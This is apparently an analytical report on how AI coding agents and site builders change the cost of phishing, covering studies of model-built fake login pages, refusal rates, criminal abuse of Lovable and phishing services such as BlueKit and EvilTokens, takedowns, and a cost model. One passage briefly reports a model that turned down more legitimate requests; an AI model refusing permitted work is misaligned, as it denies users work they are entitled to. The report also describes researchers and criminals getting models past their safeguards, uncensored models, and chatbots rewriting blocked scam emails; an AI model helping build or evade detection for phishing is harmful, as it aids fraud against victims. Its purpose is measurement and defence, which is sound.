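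The pages also did not look very convincing. Ji and colleagues recruited 61 people online to view generated pages side by side with the originals and rate their similarity from 1 ("not similar at all") to 5 ("nearly identical"). The average rating was 2.02, and the best model averaged 3.05. Wells Fargo, which had the most complicated login page, got the lowest ratings. But phishing victims do not normally see the real page next to the fake one, so these ratings probably understate how many people the pages would fool.

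Missing or broken logos were among the raters' most frequent complaints. An automated check found the right logo on 18.2% of the generated pages and 42.2% of the kits, which usually include the real image file. It found no Wells Fargo logos, even in the 19 real Wells Fargo kits. A separate logo-matching detector flagged nine of those kits, so the first check probably failed to recognise the logo, and both percentages are likely too low.

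Kits were also much bigger. Their pages averaged 28,551 *tokens*, the chunks of text that AI models read and write, while each model's pages averaged between 199 and 811. Some of the difference is padding and disguised code, but it suggests that the models were producing something closer to a bare login form than to a finished kit. The models' pages were also more repetitive. Of these, 73% fell into the largest group of near-identical pages for their model and brand, compared with about 20% of the kits. Defenders may be able to recognise such pages as they recognise a popular kit.

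Ji and colleagues tested models that wrote the code in a single attempt, without running it. An agent can submit a test entry to its own form, see that nothing was saved and fix the fault. Forms that saved nothing accounted for 41% of the failures, so the same models would probably do much better as agents than the 38.7% success rate in the study.

The cost per page was small. The most expensive commercial model cost $0.71 and took 93 seconds, while one of the three that beat the kits cost a fifth of a cent and took 22 seconds. Including the cost of failed pages, each working page cost about $2 with the expensive model and less than a third of a cent with the cheaper one. But even a free page saves an attacker imitating PayPal very little, because PayPal kits were already easy to get.

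Agents probably save phishers the most on targets that kit authors have ignored, such as a regional hospital's staff portal, but neither study tests this properly. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose famous brands because a model might do worse on a company that rarely appears in its training data. Malloy and Bissyandé were interested in attacks on chosen individuals and companies, but they used only one target site. Current models may do almost as well on obscure companies as on famous ones, because an agent that can look at the site it is copying depends less on its training data.

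### How often do models refuse?

Malloy and Bissyandé contradict themselves on refusals. They write in their methods that no model refused to produce a response, but in their results they name two that did, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Mistral Medium 3. The token counts support the second account. Claude Opus 4.5 used about 520 tokens, too few to build a website, while the other four Claude models used between 370,000 and 1.2 million each. Of the sixteen models that never produced a working page, two therefore failed because they refused, and the other fourteen failed for technical reasons.

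In *PhishGen*, models refused only 3.2% of requests. The team was trying to get past the models' safeguards, so this rate is closer to what a persistent attacker would face than to what someone openly asking for a phishing site would. GPT 5 accounted for 390 of the 975 refusals. It also often produced pages that would be useless to a phisher, either because they were generic login pages that did not mention the brand or because they sent visitors to the real site without saving their details. The refusal rate does not include these pages, and Ji and colleagues do not claim that the model made them useless deliberately.

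The study also included "uncensored" models, which are openly available models modified to remove their safeguards, all of them small. These answered nearly every request, but even the best produced working pages less than half the time. Among the models in this study, a phisher who wanted to avoid refusals therefore had to accept worse code.

Models were far less helpful when researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute asked for help with fraud itself. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models in conversations about romance scams, identity theft and impersonating chief executives. The models refused or gave only generic information in 88.5% of the 20,088 evaluations. Models with their safeguards removed gave ready-to-use or more useful material in 22.5% of responses, compared with 5.6% across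 all models.

The difference from *PhishGen* is probably partly due to the task. A plan for a romance scam has few innocent uses, whereas a login page is ordinary web development until somebody uses it to impersonate a company. Refusal is therefore a weak safeguard against copying in particular, because the model often cannot identify the page's purpose.

The companies' own tests cover newer models but combine phishing with other misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports a test of 61 malicious requests to its coding agent, such as writing malware. The model refused 90.3% of the time over ten runs of each request. It also refused 85.71% of 112 harmful tasks that involved operating a computer. Anthropic ran both tests without the safeguards it adds to the released product.

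A 90.3% refusal rate is not enough to work out whether a phisher could succeed by trying again. If every request had the same chance of getting through, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed about 64% of the time (1 − 0.903¹⁰). But the model may refuse most kinds of request every time and a few kinds never. Trying again would then make no difference, and the result would depend on whether phishing sites are among the kinds it refuses, which Anthropic does not report.

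Refusal rates also vary between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 refused fewer of the malicious coding requests than Fable 5.1 (83.6%) but more of the computer tasks (93.75%). In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was much more reliable than Sonnet 4.6 at refusing malicious coding requests but also turned down more legitimate ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model acts more safely than its predecessor when people ask it to carry out harmful tasks such as fraud, a category much broader than phishing sites.

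### Putting the page online

An *AI site builder* is a commercial service that designs and publishes a website from a written request. These services produce a working site within minutes and require no programming knowledge. The best evidence that they work comes from lawful use. In *One Tool, One Taste* (2026), 73 graduate students each picked a different real business, such as a bakery or a nail salon, and built a promotional website for it on a site builder called Lovable. General-purpose coding agents can do the same job. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) describes agents that design, write and deploy complete applications from plain-language instructions.

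Publishing a fake login page involves the same technical steps as publishing a bakery's home page, so a phisher would face much the same costs unless the service intervened. In *VibeScamming* (2025), Guardio Labs, a security company that sells protection against scams, tried to get ChatGPT, Claude and Lovable to help a beginner run a phishing campaign. Lovable produced a convincing Microsoft login page and automatically put it online at a free subdomain, according to SC Media's *Lovable AI most likely to be harnessed in phishing*. This 2025 test is poor evidence of what any of the three companies would allow now.

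Neither the students nor Guardio needed to buy a domain name that resembled a real company's. Buying one requires opening an account with a registrar and paying, and the tests described here do not show whether an agent can do that without a person's help. A free subdomain avoids the purchase, but its address includes the hosting company's name. Attackers evidently accept that sometimes, since Trend Micro, another security company, has seen them using the free hosting on AI development platforms.

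### Keeping many sites running

An agent that managed a whole phishing operation would have to check which sites were still up, replace those that were down, and update the links in new messages. It might have to keep this up for days or weeks while hosting companies and blocklist operators tried to stop it.

The closest public test, in Anthropic's September 2026 system card, covers political influence campaigns. Anthropic told its models to run a campaign lasting several weeks on simulated social media platforms, for example to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting. The models could create accounts, post and track results. To test whether they could keep going, Anthropic had the simulation ban accounts and limit the rate of posting. At the highest difficulty, Mythos 5.1 had median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in the two scenarios, up from 24.0 and 23.5 for its predecessor,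 Mythos 5.

Anthropic tested a version of each model with reduced safety training to measure what the model could do if it didn't refuse. The fully trained versions refused the task.

Replacing banned accounts is quite similar to replacing blocked websites, so the result suggests an agent that does not refuse could manage the routine parts of a phishing operation. But the accounts and their audience were simulated, and the score covers the whole campaign, so it does not show how many accounts survived or what replacing them would have cost. A real phisher would also have to deal with registrars, payment checks and hosting companies that look for connections between accounts.

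It is also unclear whether this job needs an AI agent, since the rock-phish gang seems to have automated part of it by 2007. Ordinary software can restart a site from a saved copy. An agent would be more useful when something unexpected happens, such as a host changing its sign-up process, because a programmer would otherwise have to fix the software.

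## What have criminals been seen doing with AI site builders and agents?

Most evidence about how criminals use AI comes from security companies, which see attacks on their own customers and sell protection against them. AI can help a phisher make the page, write the messages, or run the operation, including putting sites online and replacing them. The evidence is by far strongest for making the page, because investigators can often trace a page to the service that built it. The evidence on messages is mostly sellers advertising AI features, and there is very little public evidence of agents running phishing operations.

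### Pages from AI site builders

Trend Micro first saw criminals putting fake captcha pages on AI-powered web development platforms in January 2025. (A captcha is a test that asks visitors to show they are human.) The activity rose sharply from February to April, subsided, and picked up again in August. Trend Micro counted 98 of these sites on three platforms, including 43 on Lovable, the site builder that put a fake Microsoft login page online in Guardio's test.

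The email security company Proofpoint found abuse of Lovable on a much larger scale. According to its *Cybercriminals Abuse AI Website Creation App For Phishing*, it had flagged tens of thousands of Lovable web addresses in emails as threats each month since February 2025. One campaign that February sent hundreds of thousands of messages and affected more than 5,000 organisations. Its links led to a Lovable page with a maths puzzle, and solving it took visitors to a fake Microsoft login page.

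The attackers rented that login page from Tycoon, a phishing service, and used the Lovable page only to send visitors to it. Proofpoint describes the same arrangement in a June 2025 campaign of nearly 10,000 messages that imitated Aave, a cryptocurrency platform. The Lovable page sent visitors to another site, which invited them to connect their cryptocurrency wallets. In these campaigns, the site builder gave the attackers a free address and a simple page, but it did not replace the phishing kit.

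Another campaign that month sent nearly 3,500 messages and used Lovable for the whole site. The site imitated the parcel company UPS, asked for personal and card details, and sent them to a Telegram channel. The attackers built it with a free account, and other users could copy any project made that way and change the branding. The site therefore worked much like a phishing kit, except that copies came with hosting. Lovable removed the project after Proofpoint reported it.

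Proofpoint could link these sites to Lovable because their addresses were under Lovable's domain. The addresses are good evidence that Lovable hosted the pages, and fairly good evidence that AI wrote them. They don't show how much the AI contributed to each site, because some attackers may have copied an existing project and changed a few words.

Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published two examples from May 2025. One page offered a free coupon and the other gift cards, and both linked to sites that collected login details. Unit 42 attributed both to a popular AI site builder but did not explain how it made the connection. It called the attacks it had seen on such builders "relatively rudimentary" and thought they might not deceive most people.

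Unit 42 also tested a builder by asking it for a site about Palo Alto Networks. Within seconds, the builder produced a plausible-looking site with convincing descriptions of the company's products, but the site did not copy the company's real design. It might have fooled someone who had never seen the real site, but a login page made this way would be a poor imitation of one that people use every day.

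The fake government pages in KELA's *Vibe Coding* (2026) were much better copies. KELA, which sells criminal-forum monitoring and takedown services, found several pages that imitated the login page of a government-related agency, and calls them pixel-perfect. It does not name the agency or give the exact number of pages. The attackers had bought lookalike domain names, so the addresses did not include a site builder's name. KELA identified the builder as Lovable because the attackers had left Lovable's logo as the browser tab icon.

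Of these cases, the government pages are the most relevant to an attacker's costs. Phishers who used Lovable to imitate Microsoft or UPS mainly saved on hosting. But few phishing kits covered government agencies, so without a site builder, the attackers behind the government pages may well have needed a programmer. This is only one case, though, and KELA does not report how many people the pages fooled or how long they stayed up.

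### Phishing services that advertise AI

In 2025, Proofpoint wrote that AI-written emails and scripts had so far had "little impact" on the attacks it saw. By 2026, several sellers of phishing tools were advertising AI features, mostly for writing messages. The best-documented of these tools is BlueKit, a phishing service that first appeared on a prominent cybercrime forum in April 2026.

Researchers at the data security company Varonis got access to BlueKit and tried it. *Meet Bluekit* (2026) describes a single control panel where a customer can buy a domain, choose a template, set up the site and read the stolen data. BlueKit also offered an AI assistant, which the researchers asked to plan a campaign against a senior executive at an invented company. They had expected something close to a finished attack, but the assistant produced an outline with placeholders for links and other content,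 and text that still needed editing.

The weak result may come from the model. The menu listed several commercial models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, but these needed extra set-up that the researchers did not have, so they could use only the default, a version of Meta's Llama with its refusals removed. Ji and colleagues also found that uncensored models rarely refused but wrote worse phishing pages. Customers who connected a stronger model might get better drafts, though that model would be more likely to refuse.

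Varonis had hoped to find BlueKit in a live campaign but had not reported one by the end of April. Varonis regarded the kit as still in development, while CloudSEK, another security company, calls it mature and scalable. BlueKit's developer was releasing updates quickly, so the two companies may have examined different versions.

Malwarebytes' *AI-powered phishkit arms criminals with account-hijacking tools in 10 minutes* (2026) tracked BlueKit over the following months. Varonis had reported more than 40 templates in April, and by September the service offered pages for 97 brands in 176 variants. The library grew quickly but is still much smaller than the one Google attributes to Lighthouse.

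BlueKit's developer may have used a coding agent to add templates so quickly. If so, neither BlueKit's customers nor the researchers who tested it would be able to see AI's main contribution. But the developer could also have hired programmers or copied other people's kits, and none of the three companies presents evidence either way.

Phishing services already did some of the things that might be credited to AI. Malwarebytes stresses that BlueKit lets people run campaigns without deep technical knowledge, but phishing services were meant to do that before they had AI assistants. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *2 PhaaS 2 Furious* (2026) examined a dozen services sold in Chinese-language criminal markets and found that all of them were mature and made it easier for Chinese criminals to get started.

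AI is more central to two other products. In October, *New PhaaS Platform Uses AI to Craft Phishing Lures and Mask Malicious* (Maundrill, 2026) described Athena StealthRoute, a phishing service with an "AI Studio" for writing messages. In November, *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, 2026) described TheMailer, a $6,000 kit that tests scam emails against spam filters and uses chatbots to rewrite any that are blocked.

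TheMailer automates a loop of testing and rewriting that a person would otherwise do by hand, so it could lower the cost of reaching victims, a separate expense from the website. Its price suggests the seller expects buyers to earn far more than $6,000 from it. But an asking price doesn't show how many people bought the kit or whether its messages get through more often.

### Are agents running phishing operations?

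Netcraft's figures for the first half of 2026 come closest to answering this question. *US financial sector hit by 40,000 phishing URLs in H1 2026* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Netcraft found nearly 40,000 phishing addresses aimed at American financial firms, about 220 a day. About one in eight used free hosting. The article names automated AI agents as one of the forces behind the campaigns, along with a new hosting company that accounted for 3% of the phishing.

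The 40,000 figure covers phishing addresses of every kind, so it can't be used to estimate how many sites agents built. Neither can the one in eight on free hosting, about 5,000 addresses, because phishers used free hosting long before coding agents existed, and an agent can also work with a purchased domain. Netcraft's report is evidence that one experienced company believes phishers are using agents in these campaigns, but the totals don't measure how much of the work agents do.

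In June, researchers at the security company Huntress told Axios that criminals were automating entire attacks, not only the emails. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) links this to a steep rise in device-code phishing, in which the attacker tricks people into approving a login on the attacker's device. Axios also notes that criminals generally lack the money and computing power to use the most advanced AI systems. If so, tests of the newest models overstate what most phishers can do today, although cheaper models keep improving.

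Criminals can automate phishing sites without AI agents. BlueKit's customers, for example, can buy domains and set up sites through an ordinary control panel. A very large number of addresses is therefore weak evidence that agents were used. *FBI takes out huge AI-powered phishing service using over a million URLs* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes Outsider Enterprise, the service the FBI acted against in June, as AI-powered, but the FBI's action does not show how many of the service's addresses AI produced.

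KELA claims more than its evidence supports. It writes that attackers use AI to create hundreds of addresses automatically and to keep changing a page's code, and that this "is not a projection". Its evidence is Proofpoint's count of Lovable addresses and Guardio's test, which both show that site builders can make and host phishing pages. Neither shows an agent managing hundreds of them.

KELA also gives a more modest summary that fits the cases better: "the skill barrier moved, not the attack". Every documented campaign uses a familiar kind of fraud, such as a fake login page, a parcel notice or a gift card offer. AI has made parts of these attacks faster or opened them to people who cannot program. Anything that stops a conventional phishing site, such as a browser warning or a suspended domain, should therefore also work on one built with AI.

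### How can anyone tell that AI built a site?

The clearest signs that a phishing site was made with an AI site builder include an address under the builder's domain, the builder's logo in the browser tab, and the badge that Lovable puts on sites made with free accounts. These signs are fairly reliable when present, but paying customers can remove the badge and use their own domain, so investigators will miss many sites made by careful attackers. The government pages KELA reported would have looked like any other phishing site if the attackers had changed one icon.

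Phishing sites made with coding agents are even harder to trace to an AI tool than those made with site builders. A site builder normally hosts what it makes, but an agent may write the files on the attacker's own computer. The attacker can then put them on any server, and the address would not show that an agent was involved. When Unit 42 sorted the AI services that phishers misused by type, site builders accounted for 40.4% and coding assistants for only 0.3%. The low figure could mean that few phishers used coding assistants in 2025, or that Unit 42 could not tell when they did.

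Writing assistants made up 29.6% of the misused services in Unit 42's figures, but the phishing pages Unit 42 found on those platforms were simple and showed no clear sign that AI had written them. The attackers seem to have used the platforms as free hosting, so some of the apparent misuse of AI is misuse of web hosting.

When a site has no builder's mark, investigators have to judge from its code or design whether AI made it. Heavily commented code is one possible sign, because AI models often add notes explaining each step. But programmers also write comments, especially in templates meant for other people to edit, such as phishing kits. Comments are also easy to delete, so their absence is weak evidence that a person wrote the code.

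KELA suggests searching for pages that look identical but whose file names and form destinations keep changing. This could help defenders find related sites, but it doesn't distinguish AI-built sites from kit-built ones very well, because sites built from one popular kit can show much the same pattern.

The internet security company Zscaler has published the largest count of AI-built sites. Help Net Security's *Cybercriminals are moving away from mass phishing campaigns* reports that Zscaler's researchers identified 413,524 "AI-generated website instances" and classed 37,447 of them (9%) as malicious. The largest share of the activity came from AI tools that the researchers could not identify, so they must have used some method other than looking for a known builder's mark to detect those sites. If that method wrongly labels even a small share of ordinary websites as AI-made, the total could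 be far too high, because there are so many ordinary websites.

Phishing messages can also mention AI without being made with it. Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) describes campaigns that used the names of AI products to attract victims. In one that Microsoft detected on 5 May 2026, a message about ChatGPT led to a phishing kit that collected card details. A count of "AI phishing" that included such cases would partly measure how often criminals use AI product names as bait.

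### Why the companies' counts cannot be added together

The published counts differ in what they measure, as the table shows.

| Source | What the company counted | Number | Why it is not a count of AI-built phishing sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend Micro | Sites with fake captcha pages on three platforms, 2025 | 98 | Covers only one kind of page |
| Proofpoint | Lovable addresses flagged as threats in email, from February 2025 | Tens of thousands a month | One site can have many addresses, and some sites delivered malware |
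| Help Net Security, on Zscaler | AI-generated website instances classed as malicious | 37,447 | Includes fake apps and other malicious sites as well as phishing |
| Udinmwen, on Netcraft | Phishing addresses aimed at US financial firms, first half of 2026 | Nearly 40,000 | Includes sites built without AI |

In the same year, Trend Micro counted 43 Lovable sites of one type, while Proofpoint counted every malicious Lovable address it saw in email, which came to tens of thousands a month, so the two figures are compatible. A single site could appear in both counts, and in Zscaler's if it was still being used later, so adding the numbers could count it more than once. The total would also miss any site that none of the companies saw.

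A security company's takedown count also rises when its business grows. Bacudo (2026), in *Netcraft wins five more top US banks as takedowns rise*, reports that Netcraft had passed 4.1 million takedowns for 2026 by early September, more than in the whole of 2025. Netcraft attributed the increase to more customers, more AI-driven attacks, and wider coverage of domains, phone scams and social media. Only the second reason is about what criminals did. The new customers included five of the 12 largest American financial institutions, so Netcraft may now find more phishing against American banks simply because it is looking for more of it.

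Figures can change meaning as other outlets repeat them. According to Axios, Huntress saw 1,380% more device-code phishing in the first four months of 2026 than in the second half of 2025. SC Media's *EvilTokens phishing service scales attacks 1,380% with AI integration* (2026) uses the same percentage for one service's growth from the previous year, and attributes that growth largely to AI. Axios' version is safer to use because Huntress gave its report to Axios first, while SC Media was summarising another outlet's article.

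## What happens after a phishing service is shut down?

In a *service shutdown*, police, courts or companies act against a whole phishing service rather than a single site. This should do more damage, because hundreds of customers lose their tools at once. But if coding agents let the operators rebuild their software in a few days, shutdowns might achieve little. Outsider Enterprise, EvilTokens and Tycoon 2FA all lost domains to shutdowns in 2026, and researchers have measured what happened next for two of them.

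### Outsider Enterprise

Outsider Enterprise, a China-based phishing service, had sold kits and hosting since July 2023, according to CyberScoop. Its customers sent phishing links by text message. Google's *How we're combatting AI scams with security, legislation and more* connects the service to 9,000 fake websites and over a million web addresses, an average of more than 100 addresses per site. It also reports that Android users received 2.5 million texts with Outsider links in two weeks of May 2026.

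Customers paid $88 a week or $200 a month, according to MEXC's account of Google's legal complaint, *Google sues Chinese AI phishing ring as FBI seizes domains* (2026). The FBI estimates that they stole about 3.8 million payment cards and caused $1.9 billion in losses, SecurityWeek reports, while Google puts the losses only "in the millions". The FBI's figures work out at $500 a card, the minimum loss per stolen card under American sentencing guidelines, so the FBI may have multiplied the number of cards by $500 instead of adding up actual thefts.

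Google alleges that the group used AI tools, including its own Gemini, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google sues suspected AI scam network* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that the service coached buyers to generate scam sites with Gemini. More of the sites probably came from ordinary templates than from AI. Group-IB, which sells phishing detection and takedowns, describes a control panel with 267 ready-made templates that customers could edit without coding skills, and does not say that AI made any of them. However, Group-IB recognises Outsider's pages by file names that the kit always uses, so it would miss a page that a customer had generated separately.

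Google sued on 12 June 2026, and the FBI announced its part, Operation Ghost Hook, a day later. According to CyberScoop, the FBI seized several domains belonging to the group's main administrative servers, thousands of domains that customers had registered through American companies, a Shopify store, and about $100,000 from payment wallets. It also used the group's Telegram bot to get information about customers. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Outsider Phishing Kit Survives Takedown With 700 New Pages* that the FBI seized the servers themselves, but CyberScoop and SecurityWeek mention only the servers' domains. If the FBI seized only the domains, the operators may have kept the servers and the data on them.

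Group-IB found more than 700 new Outsider pages in the month after the lawsuit, about 4% of the earlier monthly average. It had identified over 100,000 pages between December 2025 and May 2026, or nearly 17,000 a month. Its researchers also received a text imitating Singapore's transport authority three weeks after the FBI's announcement, so at least some customers still had a working service.

Group-IB also reports 700 new domains, compared with more than 10,000 before the operation, but does not say how long it took to find the earlier ones. If it found them all in the same six months, the number of new domains fell by nearly 60%. If it had been counting since 2023, the number may not have fallen at all. The evidence that Outsider shrank is therefore weaker than the page count suggests.

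### EvilTokens

EvilTokens relied heavily on device-code phishing, which abuses a sign-in method meant for smart TVs and printers, where entering a password is hard. People approve the sign-in by typing a short code into a web page on another device.

Victims enter the attacker's code on Microsoft's real login page, so a coding agent's ability to imitate login pages is of little use here. Attackers still need a message, and often a page of their own, to persuade people to enter the code.

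Huntress' *EvilTokens and the Rise of AI-Powered Phishing* confirms that the 1,380% rise Axios reported covers device-code phishing in general. That is nearly 15 times as many attacks. Huntress compared four months of 2026 with six months of 2025, so if it used raw totals, the monthly rate rose about 22-fold.

ThaiCERT's *Alert* (2026), from Thailand's computer emergency team, cites a finding by the security company Push Security that device-code phishing pages had multiplied about 37 times. EvilTokens launched in February 2026, so it can't account for the whole rise. It also soon had many competitors, as the alert reports at least 11 device-code kits by April.

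Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft and partners disrupt EvilTokens, a comprehensive cybercrime service for financial fraud*, reports that EvilTokens charged $1,500 to join and a recurring subscription of $500. SC Media, citing Huntress, gives tiers from $600 to $1,500, which may be the prices of separate products. About 1,000 criminals used the service, according to Microsoft. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase traced about $1.1 million in revenue up to June, from more than 700 payment addresses. This averages roughly $1,500 per address, the same as one joining fee, so many customers may have left without renewing, or they may have paid later fees from other addresses or in ways that Coinbase could not trace.

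EvilTokens customers paid partly for a chatbot that searched a victim's inbox for payments, invoices and people worth impersonating. Microsoft says this work used to take criminals days or weeks, and that EvilTokens largely automated it within minutes. The chatbot saved time on turning access to the inbox into money, after the phishing had already worked.

AI also helped to build the service. Greig (2026), in *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals*, reports that investigators found it was largely "vibe coded", meaning the operators had AI write most of the software. Kapko reports more cautiously that AI produced portions of it. mnemonic, another security company, also concluded that the developers had used AI. Microsoft identified two primary operators and believes that others supported them. These findings are much better evidence than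 the rapid growth of BlueKit's template library that AI has helped criminals build a phishing service, but they do not show how long the same people would have taken without AI.

On 15 September, acting on a court order, Microsoft and its partners seized 50 websites and disabled more than 175 other domains (Greig says 150). Three days later, London's Metropolitan Police arrested two men and released them on bail while the investigation continued. Microsoft linked EvilTokens to more than 12,000 compromised inboxes at over 10,000 organisations, or about 12 inboxes per EvilTokens customer. *See No EvilTokens* (Daniel, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) gives a separate figure of more than 8,700 compromised accounts from SpyCloud, a company that took part in the operation. Microsoft could match only 13 complaints to the FBI with the service. Those complaints reported losses of about $1.7 million,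 a total Microsoft regards as conservative.

There seems to be no public count of EvilTokens activity since the shutdown. The closest evidence is about a rival, Kali365, which the FBI named in a public warning on 21 May. ThreatRoundup's *Kali365 Never Died* (2026) summarises an analysis by the researcher Newton Paul, who found that the operator had rebranded its own part of the service while resellers kept the old name. On 16 September, a version called Nova branched off from the resellers' code. The last Kali365 reseller build and the first Nova build were 83 minutes apart. By late November, Paul counted 147 Nova control panels online and called Nova the most common phishing panel he was seeing.

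Nova appeared one day after the court order against EvilTokens, so some of its customers may have come from that service, but the timing could be a coincidence. Kali365 faced less disruption than EvilTokens because a public warning does not remove a service's domains or lead directly to arrests. Its case shows how quickly operators can rename a service and how little a warning alone may achieve.

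### Tycoon 2FA

Tycoon 2FA, the phishing service that supplied the fake Microsoft login in the large Lovable campaign of February 2025, has the longest follow-up record of the three. Microsoft, Europol and others acted against it on 4 March 2026. CyberScoop's *Microsoft Digital Crimes Unit* reports that Microsoft seized 330 domains and named the alleged creator in a civil complaint.

CyberMaxx, a security company, says that Tycoon 2FA resumed full operations within 14 days of its shutdown, but Microsoft (2026) reports that phishing linked to the service from April to June was 92% below its average before the shutdown. Both could be roughly right if the operators restored the system within two weeks but most of their customers did not come back.

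The 92% fall probably overstates the shutdown's effect, because Tycoon 2FA may already have been in decline. Okta's *Tycoon 2FA phishing actors disperse, branch into new attacks* counts attempts against Microsoft customers who use Okta, a company that manages logins. Okta detected 11,199 attempts in July 2025, 5,982 in August, and 885 in the month before the shutdown. That is also a fall of 92%, and it happened before Microsoft acted. Okta then saw more attempts in the weeks after the shutdown.

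Okta covers only some of Microsoft's customers, so the timing of Tycoon 2FA's decline may have differed elsewhere. How much the shutdown contributed to the decline depends on which earlier months Microsoft averaged. If those months included summer 2025, when Okta's numbers were highest, the average would have been well above the level just before the shutdown.

### What is hard to rebuild?

| Service | What investigators took | People | Activity afterwards |
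|---|---|---|---|
| Tycoon 2FA, March 2026 | 330 domains | Alleged creator named in a civil complaint | Running within 14 days (CyberMaxx), but 92% less phishing in the next quarter (Microsoft) |
| Outsider Enterprise, June 2026 | Domains of the main servers, thousands of phishing domains, about $100,000 | Customer information from a Telegram bot | Over 700 new pages in a month, about 4% of the earlier rate, or 700 new domains |
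| EvilTokens, September 2026 | 50 websites, with 150 to 175 more domains disabled | Two arrests, both men released on bail | No published count |

Operators can easily restore their software. Tycoon 2FA was back in two weeks, and neither CyberMaxx nor Okta attributes its return to AI. Coding agents might have cut the two weeks to a few days, but this would matter only if customers stayed away because the software was missing. Something else seems to have kept them away, since phishing through Tycoon 2FA was still far below its earlier average months after the service returned, according to Microsoft's figures.

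Coding agents may weaken shutdowns more by creating competitors than by helping the closed service recover. Securitricks' *Device Code Phishing is an Evolution in Identity Takeover* (2026) reports that new device-code toolkits were appearing every week in May and that most of the activity seemed to involve AI-written code. If so, customers who lose one service can choose from several others, so it matters less whether the first one recovers.

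Customers lose some money when they move to another service. An Outsider customer who had just paid lost at most $200 and could probably recover that from a single stolen card. Someone who had just joined EvilTokens lost $1,500 and might have to pay a similar fee elsewhere. Even that is small compared with the average reported loss of about $130,000 in the 13 complaints that Microsoft matched.

Operators probably find it harder to regain customers' trust than to replace lost money. Outsider's customers now know that the FBI used the service's own bot to collect information about them, and the EvilTokens investigators shared intelligence on some customers with police. Operators also have to be wary of buyers. According to SecurityBrief, Tycoon 2FA's operator refused to sell directly to Microsoft's investigators and insisted on a trusted intermediary. That protects an operator but also shuts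 out new customers. Technology Record's *Microsoft leads global coalition in coordinated attack against Tycoon 2FA* reports that other operators have moved to closed channels or shut down. If many do the same, beginners will find it harder to rent a phishing service, even though the software keeps getting cheaper.

Payments are a weaker obstacle, at least when customers pay in cryptocurrency. The FBI seized about $100,000 from Outsider. Group-IB counted more than 230 buyers in the service's Telegram group. If each paid $200 a month, the seizure cost the operators about two months' income. They could open a new wallet for free. Tracing payments may hurt them more than seizing funds, because it can help investigators identify the operators and their customers.

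Microsoft says its shutdowns aim to "slow the system itself" as well as to stop one operation (*Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI*, 2026). Counts of a single service's activity can't show whether that has happened, because a phisher who left Outsider for another kit would lower Group-IB's numbers as much as one who gave up. Okta thinks that many of Tycoon 2FA's users moved to new kinds of attack, so some of the activity lost in the 92% fall may have reappeared as device-code phishing.

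Investigators may already have the data to tell which customers moved to another phishing service and which quit. Coinbase, for example, has a list of more than 700 addresses that paid EvilTokens, and could check how many began paying another service after September. The count would be a minimum, because it would miss customers who switched to new addresses.

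## How much cheaper do agents make an attack?

A coding agent can copy a web page for a dollar or two, but a phisher also has to pay for a web address, a server and a way to bring people to the site. Agents have much less effect on those costs, so the overall saving depends on what share of the total cost was building the page.

### A simple cost model

A phisher's cost per victim is roughly:

cost per victim = (design cost ÷ sites sharing the design + address + hosting + sending messages) ÷ victims reached before blocking

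- *Design cost* is whatever the phisher spends to get a working fake page. It could be the price of a kit, a programmer's fee, the charge for running an agent, or the phisher's own time.
- *Sites sharing the design* is the number of sites the phisher puts up with the same page. A $400 kit costs $40 per site if the phisher uses it for ten sites.
- *Address* is the price of a domain name, or nothing for a free subdomain.
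- *Hosting* is the cost of server space for one site.
- *Sending messages* covers writing the emails or texts, getting a list of targets, and paying to send in bulk.
- *Victims reached before blocking* counts the people who enter usable details before a browser warning, a takedown or anything else cuts off the visitors.

People who look at the page and leave are not victims in this sense. Oest and colleagues found that at least 7.42% of the customers they observed visiting phishing pages later suffered fraud, so getting ten victims would take up to about 135 visitors. The model also leaves out the work of turning stolen details into money.

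This example uses invented numbers to show how the model behaves. The address, hosting and messages together cost $160 per site, and each site reaches ten victims.

| Target and method | Design cost per site | Other costs per site | Victims | Cost per victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common brand, with a kit | $40 | $160 | 10 | $20.00 |
| Common brand, with an agent | $2 | $160 | 10 | $16.20 |
| One unusual target, with a hired programmer | $1,000 | $160 | 10 | $116.00 |
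| One unusual target, with an agent | $20 | $160 | 10 | $18.00 |

The agent saves 19% on a common brand and 84% on the unusual target. The $2 is close to the highest cost Malloy and Bissyandé listed for any agent ($1.70), and the $20 allows for several attempts at a harder page. Ten victims per site is within the range of the earlier measurements, which run from less than one on Han and colleagues' decoy server to about 18 in Moore and Clayton's estimate.

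### What limits the saving

An agent can save at most what the page would have cost without it. In the example, a site imitating a common brand costs $200, of which $40 is design, so even a free page would cut the cost per victim by only 20%. The agent already saves 19%, so a better or cheaper one could save at most another 20 cents per victim. For the unusual target, design makes up 86% of the cost, so an agent could save a much larger share.

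The 84% saving also applies only if the phisher uses the page once. If the phisher puts up five sites with the programmer's page, the design cost falls to $200 per site and each victim costs $36. An agent would bring that down to $16.40, a saving of 54%. So agents help most with one-off attacks on a single organisation. Malloy and Bissyandé argue that the cost of coding and hosting copies of real websites had kept this kind of spear phishing from spreading.

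The saving on the page is also a larger share of the total cost when the other costs are lower, for example because of free hosting or AI-written messages. If address, hosting and messages cost $40 per site instead of $160, the agent would cut a kit user's cost per victim by nearly half, from $8 to $4.20.

Agents save newcomers who cannot program more than they save skilled phishers. Suppose a phisher who can write code spends $200 worth of time on the page for the unusual target. That phisher then pays $36 per victim, while a newcomer who has to hire a programmer pays $116. With an agent, both pay $18, which saves the skilled phisher half and the newcomer 84%. Newcomers who only want to imitate PayPal save much less, because they could already get a working page from a kit.

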